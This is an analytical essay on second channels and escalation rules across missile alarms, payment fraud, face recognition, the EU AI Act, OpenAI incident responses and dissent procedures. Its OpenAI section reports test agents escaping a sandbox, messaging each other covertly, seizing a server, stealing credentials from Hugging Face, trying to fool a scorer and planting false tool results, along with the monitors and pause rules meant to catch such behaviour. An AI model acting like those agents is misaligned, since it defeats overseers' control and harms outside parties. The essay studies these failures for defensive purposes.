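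Second channels do not necessarily stop actions that have already begun. On 3 June, the Pacific command's airborne post prepared for take-off as a routine part of the conference. It took off after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no threat, and the National Security Archive says it stayed in the air for several hours.

Timing may have mattered more than the official reports suggest. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, recalled that Odom woke him at 3 a.m. with news of an attack, then called again to say it involved 2,200 missiles. A third call, reporting that other warning systems had detected no launches, came a minute before Brzezinski meant to phone the president. The story comes second-hand from a colleague's memoirs, and its date is disputed. The National Security Archive placed it in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

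After June, NORAD and SAC changed the procedure as well as the equipment. Until then, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force at any sign of attack. Hart and Goldwater report that, under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. NORAD also stopped using blank warnings to test its lines and gave its staff a display of outgoing messages. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes how NORAD moved software testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds.

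Checking a missile warning with two kinds of sensor cannot settle every question. On 15 March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise involved four real missiles, and the early flight path of one was consistent with a target in the United States. More sensors could have confirmed the launch without showing where that missile would land.

### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Physics Today reports that he reached this conclusion because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing.

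The radars were the only second channel, and they may not have helped much yet. Petrov told the news agency TASS that he made his call two minutes after the alarm, according to the PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020). Physics Today notes that the radars would have picked up real missiles only minutes later. If both are right, the radars would have shown nothing at that moment even during an attack. When a second channel detects nothing, that counts as evidence only if the channel has had time to detect something.

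It is also unclear what else Petrov consulted. A PIR Center article points out that in some interviews he said he was forbidden to use reports from the operators watching the satellite monitors, while in others he said that their failure to see a launch helped him decide. This contradiction is a fair reason for doubt, even though the article is openly hostile to his fame.

Contrary to popular accounts, Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), which praises his judgement, explains that the computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, whatever he thought. At least three more command centres would have assessed it, and only the top level could decide to act. The project also argues that the Soviet Union would not have launched missiles until nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. According to the PIR Center, the main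 warning centre was responsible for checking the satellite alarm against other sensors.

The alarm was therefore subject to a mandatory escalation rule and, at least on paper, a second channel, so the system did not depend on one officer staying calm. How well the higher levels would have worked is less certain. The project's author is sure that one of them would have recognised the false alarm, but also says that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed it.

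### What averted disasters leave out

These alarms are a selected sample, because records of a false alarm that led to nuclear war might not have survived, and historians hear mostly about the most dramatic cases. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or equipment changes between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms reached a threat assessment conference, and none reached the level that includes the president.

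None of these alarms was an attack, so the full count provides a lot of evidence about how the system rejected false alarms but none about whether it would have recognised a real attack. The senators asked whether officers who were so good at dismissing bad data could have dealt with a real attack that arrived just after it, and the same question applies to a SOC.

The reassuring accounts often came from people responsible for the system. Brown told Carter that the 1979 alarm was, on the whole, reassuring. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan disagreed, arguing that the same alarm could have gone much worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test, and that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip rather than the design of the organisation. The alarms are good evidence of which channels a given fault could reach, but they cannot be used to calculate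 a success rate.

### The video call in the Arup fraud

The sensor errors in these alarms were accidental, whereas in payment fraud an attacker tries to control both channels.

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that seemed to come from the company's UK-based chief financial officer, asking for a confidential transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the CFO and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million).

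Hong Kong police revealed the case that February, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. According to the police, everyone else on the call was fake. The fraudsters had probably used AI to add voices to existing videos, and the figures mostly gave instructions rather than conversing. The employee discovered the fraud only by contacting head office.

The employee's first reaction was correct, but a video call overcame it. The call seemed stronger than an email because it used a different medium and several people appeared to confirm the request. But the fraudsters had arranged the call and decided who would be on it, so the number of faces made no more difference than the number of screens had at NORAD. Anyone who can write the message and choose who answers questions about it controls both channels.

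The call fails the independence test on contact details, as the travel reply did in Ruth Pell's ticket.

In business email compromise, criminals impersonate executives or suppliers to redirect payments. The FBI advises the public to look up the company's phone number independently rather than use one the requester provides, and to verify any change in an account number or payment procedure with the person who asked for it. *Business Email Compromise: The $55 Billion Scam* (2024), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, recommends using a secondary channel to verify requests to change account details. The $55 billion covers actual and attempted losses reported from October 2013 to December 2023.

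The safest phone number for confirming a payment request is one the company held before the request arrived. Someone should still check when it last changed, because a fraudster may write to "update" a supplier's phone number and ask for money a month later. At Arup, the employee could have ended the call and rung the finance chief through the company switchboard.

Another approach is to ask a question that an impostor would not be able to answer. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive had received a call from someone imitating the chief executive's voice. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. The question worked even though the fraudster had arranged the call, because the answer came from an earlier conversation. This check is weaker than calling back, since an attacker who has read the victim's messages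 may know the answer.

A callback confirms who made the request, but not that the payment is proper. A real finance chief can be dishonest, or may be passing on a request from a fraudster. Companies therefore often require a second person to approve large transfers. The second approval adds very little if both approvers have only watched the same video call, so the second approver needs to look at something else, such as the contract or the supplier's bank details in earlier records.

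Payment cases have their own selection problem. The Arup fraud is famous because it succeeded, while a fraud stopped by a callback usually leaves no public record. The argument for callbacks therefore rests mainly on reasoning about who controls the channel. That reasoning is strong, but neither the Arup case nor the FBI's advice measures how many frauds callbacks prevent.

### How a witness can repeat a computer's mistake

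Police who use face recognition often confirm a match by showing the matched person's photograph to a witness. This looks like a clear example of a second channel because the witness has no connection to the software.

The case of Robert Williams shows why a second channel can fail. Kashmir Hill reported it in the *New York Times* in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020). In October 2018, a man stole watches worth $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. An analyst at the Michigan State Police used a blurred still from the security video to search 49 million photographs for similar faces. The search returned Williams's driving licence photo. The report to Detroit's detectives carried a warning in capital letters that the result was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest.

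The detectives put the photograph in a line-up with five others and showed the line-up to a contractor who worked on theft prevention for the shop. She chose Williams. In January 2020, police arrested him outside his home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. He was innocent, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

The contractor had not been in the shop during the theft. Her identification and the computer's both relied on the same security video. If the picture was too poor to distinguish Williams from the thief, neither identification was reliable.

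A witness who saw the crime in person would avoid that problem but could still repeat the software's mistake. The software picks out people who look like the culprit, so when it is wrong, it tends to choose a lookalike, who then goes into a line-up with people chosen in other ways. An innocent suspect has a 1 in 6 chance of being picked if the witness guesses at random among six photographs, but an innocent lookalike's chance is much higher if the witness picks the closest resemblance. The witness is therefore most likely to agree with the software when it has made a convincing mistake, so their errors are correlated.

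The later Detroit case of Porcha Woodruff had this second problem. In February 2023, police arrested her for robbery and carjacking after a face recognition match. The victim, who had met the robbers in person, picked her from a line-up that used a photograph taken about eight years earlier. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but according to her lawsuit, the woman on the security video was not visibly pregnant. Prosecutors dropped the case about a month later.

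In January 2025, the *Washington Post* reported at least eight known wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition matches. The real number could be higher, because police do not always disclose using the software. Like the missile alarms, these cases are a selected sample, though all of them are failures. They show how a witness check can go wrong, but not how often.

#### What Detroit now requires

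Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024, paying him $300,000. As the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, describes the terms, Detroit police may not:

- arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result;
- arrest someone solely because of a photo line-up that directly follows a face recognition search;
- hold a line-up based only on a face recognition lead, without independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime.

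The city also agreed to train officers on the technology's risks, including its higher rate of misidentifying people of colour, and to audit cases since 2017 in which police used it to obtain an arrest warrant.

The last of the three restrictions deals directly with the lookalike problem. Police need other evidence before the witness sees the photograph, so the line-up can no longer be the first real test of the match. Suitable evidence might be a fingerprint, phone location data or a purchase record. Williams could have provided some himself, but police arrested him without asking where he had been at the time of the theft. He was driving home from work and had posted a video from his car on Instagram.

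### Two people under the EU AI Act

Under Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, nobody may act on an identification from a remote biometric identification system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. These systems identify people by comparing them with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The rule does not apply to systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone.

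Under this broad exception, the two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A country could therefore exempt the police, who can detain someone because of a match. Article 26(10) still prevents police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a system that searches recorded images after the event.

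Article 12(3) requires the system to log certain facts about each use:

- when the use began and ended;
- which reference database the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- who took part in verifying the result under Article 14(5).

An auditor could use this log to see which two people approved a match and the image they started from. But the list does not include what each person concluded, whether either had doubts, or whether one saw the other's answer first. Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory introduction, says that one of the two may be the person operating the system, and that automatically recording the separate verifications in the log could be enough.

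These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives two new dates for high-risk systems, 2 December 2027, which covers remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028, which covers AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

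#### Are two viewers two channels?

Two people who compare the same security image with the same database photograph are using one channel, because they share the data and the tool, and the same model chose the photograph for both. If the database photograph shows a lookalike, both can work carefully and still wrongly agree that it is a match.

A second viewer can still catch careless or unskilled comparisons, which are common. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) asked people to find a target among candidates that an algorithm had selected from passport photographs. Participants made mistakes more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used such a system every day did no better than students, while specially trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. The Act's requirement for competence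 and training may therefore do more good than its requirement for two people.

Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, found that pooling several examiners' independent ratings improved accuracy. But combining one examiner with the best algorithm worked better than combining two examiners. This suggests that the kind of second judge matters as well as the number of judges, even when all of them look at the same pair of pictures. The benefit depends on the judgments being separate, but the Act does not define "separately". Two people who discuss a match before recording their answers may add little more than one.

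The table compares possible checks on a face recognition match.

| Check | What it shares with the match | Mistakes it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| A second person compares the same two photographs | Both photographs and the software's choice of candidate | Poor comparisons, but not close lookalikes |
| A witness who saw only the video picks from a line-up | The video and the choice of candidate | Obvious mismatches |
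| A witness who saw the crime picks from a line-up | The choice of candidate | Differences that the image did not show, if the witness remembers them |
| A search for a fingerprint, phone location or alibi | Nothing, if police obtain it separately | Lookalikes, because it does not depend on appearance |

The check in the first row can satisfy Article 14(5) by itself. Under Detroit's rules, police need the kind of evidence in the last row before they can even hold a line-up.

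## Two escalation decisions at OpenAI

In June 2025, OpenAI staff investigated an alert from monitoring software about a user who had described gun violence, and decided not to tell the police. In June 2026, staff investigated another alert, about a test in which the company's own AI models were misbehaving, and decided not to stop the test. There is no sign that an AI system recommended closing either case, so these decisions are better evidence about escalation rules than about automation bias.

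### Signals before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full abilities and relied on a sandbox (an isolated environment) to contain them. Inside the sandbox, agents could install software packages from a shared internal server. They learned to leave each other messages on this server and then to reach the internet through it.

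OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The table shows who noticed what, by the company's own account.

| Date | Who noticed | What they found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI does not say |
| 27 June | On-call responders | Agents in an ExploitGym run scanning the internal network and using the package server as a message board | Advised that the run did not have to stop |
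| 5 July | Incident responders | Agents had taken administrator control of the package server | Opened a security incident, took the server offline and fixed the flaws; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Security responders | Unusual activity involving accounts and permissions | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The same stolen credentials in both companies' investigations | Contained the agents; OpenAI told the public the next day |

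The breach took place between 11 and 13 July. Agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. By then, OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble three times.

The decision on 27 June is the hardest to explain, because the responders advised letting the run continue even though they had understood the alert. They had traced it to the right test, found the message board and seen that agents were using the package server to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. The responders may have considered the activity normal because the run was a hacking test.

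On 5 July the responders were restoring a server that had failed the night before under the load of the agents' activity when they found accounts and software that nobody had authorised. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the company that makes the server software. These repairs were sensible, but they did not address the agents' habit of looking for flaws. OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server on 6 July. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

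The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected any of this with Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its evidence.

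That comparison was a good second channel because each company had gathered its evidence separately, from its own side of the attack. The companies had been in touch three days earlier but missed the connection because OpenAI had asked a different question.

### Why the signals did not reach the people deciding

OpenAI says that on 5 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand the significance of agents communicating. Yet an internal team had seen the board in late May, and responders had identified it again on 27 June. The company does not say whether either group told anyone else, or who approved the restart on 7 July.

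OpenAI's general explanation is that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its categories for safety and security incidents, so recognising it can take expertise from several teams. It accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handled them.

Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, reaches a similar diagnosis from public documents. He describes "detection without decisive escalation" and argues that different teams each had only part of the information and made local decisions. His account of the early signals comes from OpenAI's report, so his agreement with it does not independently confirm the facts.

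Poor communication explains only part of what happened. With a shared case file, the leaders might have learned about the message board before the tests resumed. But the file might not have changed the decision on 27 June, when the responders already had the important facts. They needed a rule requiring a pause whenever agents crossed a network boundary, whatever the people on call thought.

Raftari also proposes requiring evidence, before restarting, that the cause of the failure is gone, including a supervised attempt to break the new boundary. In early July, OpenAI had closed the route the agents used but had not shown that the same agents could not find another.

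### What outsiders checked

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

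The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts with a lot of help from AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say they mentioned every redaction that was important to their conclusions.

Nearly all of this evidence dates from 7 July or later. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post of the same name, lists what the agreement with OpenAI left out, including the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Their work is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but the account of what staff knew and decided in May, June and early July depends on OpenAI's own statements. The Decoder reported that METR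 has since called for independent investigations of root causes and of whether a developer's fixes address them.

Journalists were harsher. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the dates and states that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. It would be more accurate to say that one team knew, since the main problem was that this information wasn't shared outside the team, or wasn't shared widely enough.

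Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls the monitoring inadequate and notes that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. This criticism is fair for 8 to 19 July, when agents operated outside the sandbox and no alert led anyone to stop them. But on 27 June the monitoring worked, and better software would have helped only if it had changed what the responders decided.

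### The 30-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Automated monitors examine this text along with the agent's actions, looking for signs such as deception or attempts to get around safeguards. The company also set out how staff should respond:

- The system should notify security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces.
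- The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment.
- If the paged teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI is also building tools to halt a whole class of tests at once and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. A wider protocol will define which behaviours staff must escalate and who may approve a restart. It will also cover problems that employees notice, as the team did in late May.

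The third rule reverses the burden of proof. The run continued on 27 June because nobody had established that it had to stop. Under the new rule, a run with a severe alert pauses unless someone establishes that it is safe to continue. The review procedure for security alerts similarly requires positive evidence that an event was harmless before an alert is closed.

The rule would have stopped the run only if the responders on 27 June had judged the alert correct. They could have done so, because agents were scanning the network. They could also have called it a false positive, because they had traced it to a hacking test. OpenAI could remove this ambiguity by stating that an alert is a false positive only if the activity did not happen or the test's written scope allowed it.

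If the alert on 19 July had fallen under this rule and the system had met its goals, the pause would have been due by about 13:03, well before the agents read the stored secrets. This assumes that somebody would have classed the alert as severe and that the runs would have stopped promptly on command.

#### The cost of needless pauses

Under this rule, teams will sometimes stop work unnecessarily. Suppose they receive 100 severe alerts a year, of which two are real, and can clear 80% of the false ones within half an hour. They would pause about 20 harmless runs a year, or ten for each real problem. If each pause costs $100,000 in idle computers and lost time, the harmless pauses would cost about $2 million a year, so the rule is worthwhile if stopping the two real problems saves more than about $1 million each. With 1,000 alerts for the same two problems, the teams would pause about 200 harmless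 runs, and the break-even point would rise to about $10 million per problem.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why alert quality matters as much as the rule. Teams that must pause for false alarms every few days will also feel pressure to declare an alert false at minute 29.

A pause is normally much easier to undo than a break-in at another company, which is a strong reason to accept some needless pauses. Raftari suggests fixing the thresholds before a test begins and measuring both false stops and missed events. He expects fixed thresholds to shorten the time from detection to containment compared with leaving the choice to staff, but he has not tested this.

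### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is a retrospective test, and the company already knew which behaviour to look for and had used what it learned from the incident to improve its searches for similar behaviour in past runs. A monitor can do very well on a case its developers have studied and worse on the next one, as happened with the most promising prompt in the code-review experiments.

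OpenAI also gives no figure for false alarms. A monitor that paged staff about every run would have caught the breach early as well.

The bigger weakness in the claim is that staff had already received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue. A page a day or so before the breach would have helped only if the people who received it had paused the tests, so the claim depends on the 30-minute rule as much as on the software.

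The monitors also need an accurate record. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had planted false tool results in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors receive. The two findings may concern different logs, but a monitor's designers would want to confirm this.

OpenAI makes a similar claim about the automated reviewer in its coding product, Codex. Before an agent takes an action that needs elevated permissions, a second model examines the action and can block it or ask the user to confirm it. The tests that led to the breach ran without this reviewer. In preliminary experiments on recordings of the incident, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

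Checking an action before it happens has a clear advantage over alerting someone afterwards, because agents can do a lot of damage in 30 minutes. But the reviewer is another AI model, so it may share blind spots with the agents it checks. OpenAI does not say how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged. With thousands of agents running unattended, there would usually be no user to ask, and each false alarm would block legitimate work.

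### The incident of 20 September

A real test came less than four weeks after OpenAI published the rules. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It was not supposed to have live internet access, but it found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to a public chatbot.

Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI reported that this led to confusion about whether the run should have been stopped at all. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

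Detection therefore met the 30-minute goal. If the alert counted as severe, the pause came about two hours late. The confusion suggests a weakness in combining automatic and human controls, because staff may assume an alert is not serious if the run does not shut down automatically. Requiring staff to stop the run themselves whenever the automatic stop fails can prevent this. The agent did little harm in the extra time, but the agents on 19 July had reached the stored secrets in less than three hours.

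TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that after the incident, OpenAI stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had made further attempts to break the system. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

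These terms are much stricter than those of early July, when tests resumed the day after the rebuilt server came online. They require justification for restarting tests as well as for continuing them. But one incident is not enough to judge how often the rules work. That would require counting severe alerts and needless pauses and recording how long each pause lasted, including in cases that never became news.

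### The Tumbler Ridge referral

The earlier decision concerned a person whose ChatGPT account OpenAI banned in June 2025. On 10 February 2026, that person killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then died by suicide. The ban became public ten days later.

Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* summarises the original *Wall Street Journal* report. Automated review had flagged the user's descriptions of gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police before the company decided not to. The account of the debate comes from anonymous sources, but OpenAI has confirmed that it flagged and banned the user, and that it considered a referral and rejected it. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted its investigators after the shootings.

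OpenAI's rule was to refer a user only if the activity indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company judged that this activity did not. OpenAI also said it tries not to over-enforce such policies because unannounced police visits can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns.

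Later that February, OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that it had changed its criteria in the preceding months and would now refer the same account. According to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, mental health and behavioural specialists now help review difficult cases, and the criteria allow for users who do not discuss a target, a method or a time.

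The company still refers to an "imminent and credible risk", so the main change seems to be what evidence it considers enough to show one. A person planning an attack may never tell a chatbot when or where, so reviewers who require those details treat missing evidence as evidence of safety. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out the commitments.

After the ban, the shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police released the shooter's name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. A ban can effectively close a case, so that nobody connects the next warning sign with the last one.

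#### The cost of reporting more people

Saying that the new criteria would have caught this user is another retrospective test, and it leaves out everyone else the criteria would catch. Suppose a company's staff review 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of the users will go on to attack someone. A strict rule might refer one of the five to the police, along with 50 other users. A broader rule might refer four of the five and 1,000 others. The police would hear about three more future attackers and 950 more people who would never have attacked anyone, or about 320 for each additional attacker.

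These figures are also invented. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews in *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) that he expects more wrongful flags. He mentioned parents whose bath-time photographs were automatically flagged as child abuse images, and innocent people who struggled to get off no-fly lists.

Pausing a test for no reason wastes OpenAI's own time and computing power, but wrongly reporting a user to the police can harm people who have no part in the decision. A novelist or a teenager with violent fantasies may face police at the door and a lasting record. Others may stop confiding in the chatbot, including some who would have accepted help.

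The 30-minute rule would therefore be a bad model for police referrals. Staff can often establish what an AI agent did by reading its logs, but they can hardly ever prove that a stranger's violent writing is harmless. Under a rule of "refer unless conclusively safe", they would send the police nearly every doubtful case. A better use of mandatory escalation is to send doubtful cases quickly to specialists with the authority to refer them, which is close to what OpenAI says it now does.

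Even a referral might not have prevented the shootings. Police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. The chats might have made officers take the danger more seriously, or officers might have treated them as one more worrying report about someone they already knew.

#### Hindsight

The employees in June 2025 did not know what the user would later do, but anyone who reads the flagged messages now does. They would have seen the account among others with violent content, most of them presumably belonging to people who harmed nobody. How alarming it should have looked depends on how much it stood out from the others, which cannot be determined from what the user did later.

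The decision on 27 June 2026 is harder to defend on the grounds that the danger was clear only in hindsight. The responders' own investigation had found agents misusing the package server and scanning the network, so they did not have to predict what an agent might do.

The Canadian authorities also asked OpenAI to review cases it had flagged earlier and make sure it had reported them properly to the RCMP. That review could provide some of the missing comparison if OpenAI counted how many old cases it would refer under the new criteria and how many of those users became violent.

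British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company failed to warn police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). The province's attorney general also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

More serious claims about the chats themselves emerged in November. Follman (2026) reported on the chatbot's advice to the shooter in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) relayed allegations that ChatGPT had helped with weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack.

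If true, these claims reflect very badly on OpenAI's safeguards. They count against the referral decision only if the chats took place before the ban and the reviewers could have read them. Chats after the ban would instead point to the failure to detect the second account. To judge the decision, an investigator would need to know what information the dozen employees had, which of them wanted to call the police, and what those employees were told.

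## Recording dissent

A dissent record from OpenAI's debate over the Tumbler Ridge referral would show who wanted to call the police and what answer they received. Such a record has three main uses. If new evidence turns up, whoever handles it can see that someone objected and reopen the case. If twenty analysts object to the same kind of closure, the SOC can look for a fault in its AI or its rules that no single objection would reveal. The record also protects the person who objected by proving that they did so before anyone knew the outcome. These uses can conflict, because letting more people read the entries makes patterns easier to find but may make people less willing to object.

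### Reporting a disagreement or resolving it

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) distinguishes two kinds of dissent system. A reporting mechanism makes leaders aware of a disagreement but puts little obligation on them to respond. A resolution mechanism is a more involved process that tries to settle the issue. Agencies tend to use resolution mechanisms for technical disagreements.

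The analyst agent that objected to isolating the wrong machine could only report its disagreement, and the objection changed nothing. Resolving an objection requires someone with authority to examine it and give a reasoned answer. That answer need not favor the dissenter or bring everyone to agreement.

The table compares four processes at three US government bodies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, has two of them.

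| | NRC non-concurrence | NRC differing professional opinion | NASA formal dissent | State Department Dissent Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Employees who write, contribute to or review a draft | Employees and contractors who dispute a settled position | People working on a programme or project | US citizens employed by the department |
| Who answers | Usually the executive above the person signing the document | Usually the head of the responsible office, after a panel reports | The next level of management, then higher levels on appeal | The Policy Planning Staff |
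| Deadline | Target of 11–15 business days | Target of 11–21 business days | No fixed number of days | Reply normally within 30–60 working days |
| Does work stop? | The document normally stays unsigned | No | Preferably, but a manager may proceed at risk | No |
| Who may read the record | Normally all NRC staff; the public if managers agree | People who need to know while the case is open; the public afterwards if managers agree | The dissenter, the managers involved and users of the project's records | A small group of senior officials |

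### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

An NRC employee can use the non-concurrence process while a document is still a draft, and the differing professional opinion process once the agency has settled its position.

At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a draft goes to a list of people who must each agree to it. Under the *NRC Non-Concurrence Process* (2020), an employee on the list who disagrees writes down the reasons and proposes alternatives, and their supervisor adds comments. A neutral coordinator and the employee agree on a summary of the issues. If the employee asked for a written evaluation, the coordinator then explains what the agency changed, or why it changed nothing, in enough detail for an independent reader to follow. The file goes back to everyone on the list, and those who had already agreed can change their minds.

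The document is normally signed only after this evaluation, and managers may not blame the objector for the delay. A SOC could copy both rules for its most serious closures, with a wait of minutes instead of days.

An employee can also avoid the process by asking to be taken off the list. The official copy then has no record of them, although the supervisor must tell the person signing the document about the disagreement. If an employee formally objects but eventually agrees, the agency keeps the form, but the final document doesn't mention the objection. The final document can therefore look more settled than the discussion was, as the university's reports did after its analysts deleted the AI's uncertainty.

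The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) sets out the process for objecting to settled positions. A panel, normally of three people, reviews the objection. The objector can propose members, and the panel normally includes one of those proposed. As far as possible, panel members should not have helped form the disputed position, and the chair may not be the objector's supervisor. The panel should judge the objection without considering the objector's qualifications or motives.

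The deciding official does not have to follow the panel's recommendations but must explain the decision in writing. Employees can then appeal to the agency's executive director for operations or, in some offices, to the commissioners, but contractors cannot appeal. Filing an objection does not release anyone from carrying out the disputed decision, though managers must consider prompt action if the objection appears to raise an immediate safety problem.

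Someone who wants confidentiality can give an unsigned objection to a manager who agrees to file it for them. The manager then passes messages between the objector and the panel. The protection is imperfect, because the files are subject to freedom of information requests.

#### Making the process faster

The NRC's earlier target for a differing professional opinion was 135 business days, about six months, which it did not always meet. Non-concurrences took 59 business days. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that in March the agency introduced the much shorter targets in the table. Staff assigned to a case now work on nothing else, and the agency first checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue. A new screening tool ranks each objection by its importance for safety, and the agency allocates resources accordingly.

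Mike King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the reviews will be just as thorough. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days, which is good evidence that the process can be faster but doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

Speed helps dissenters. Colleagues resent an objection less if it holds up their work for two weeks instead of three months, and an answer that arrives after six months may be too late to matter. The screening is the weak point, because the agency has to rate an issue's importance before it has fully examined the objection, and people often object because they think everyone else has underestimated the danger.

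### NASA's formal dissent process

After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators found that engineers had been concerned about damage from a piece of foam, but managers had not obtained the images the engineers wanted. NASA's rules for managing space flight projects (NPR 7120.5) now give people who disagree with a decision a formal way to take their disagreement to higher management. A team member can agree, disagree but support the decision, or raise a formal dissent. Each person decides whether an issue is important enough for a formal dissent.

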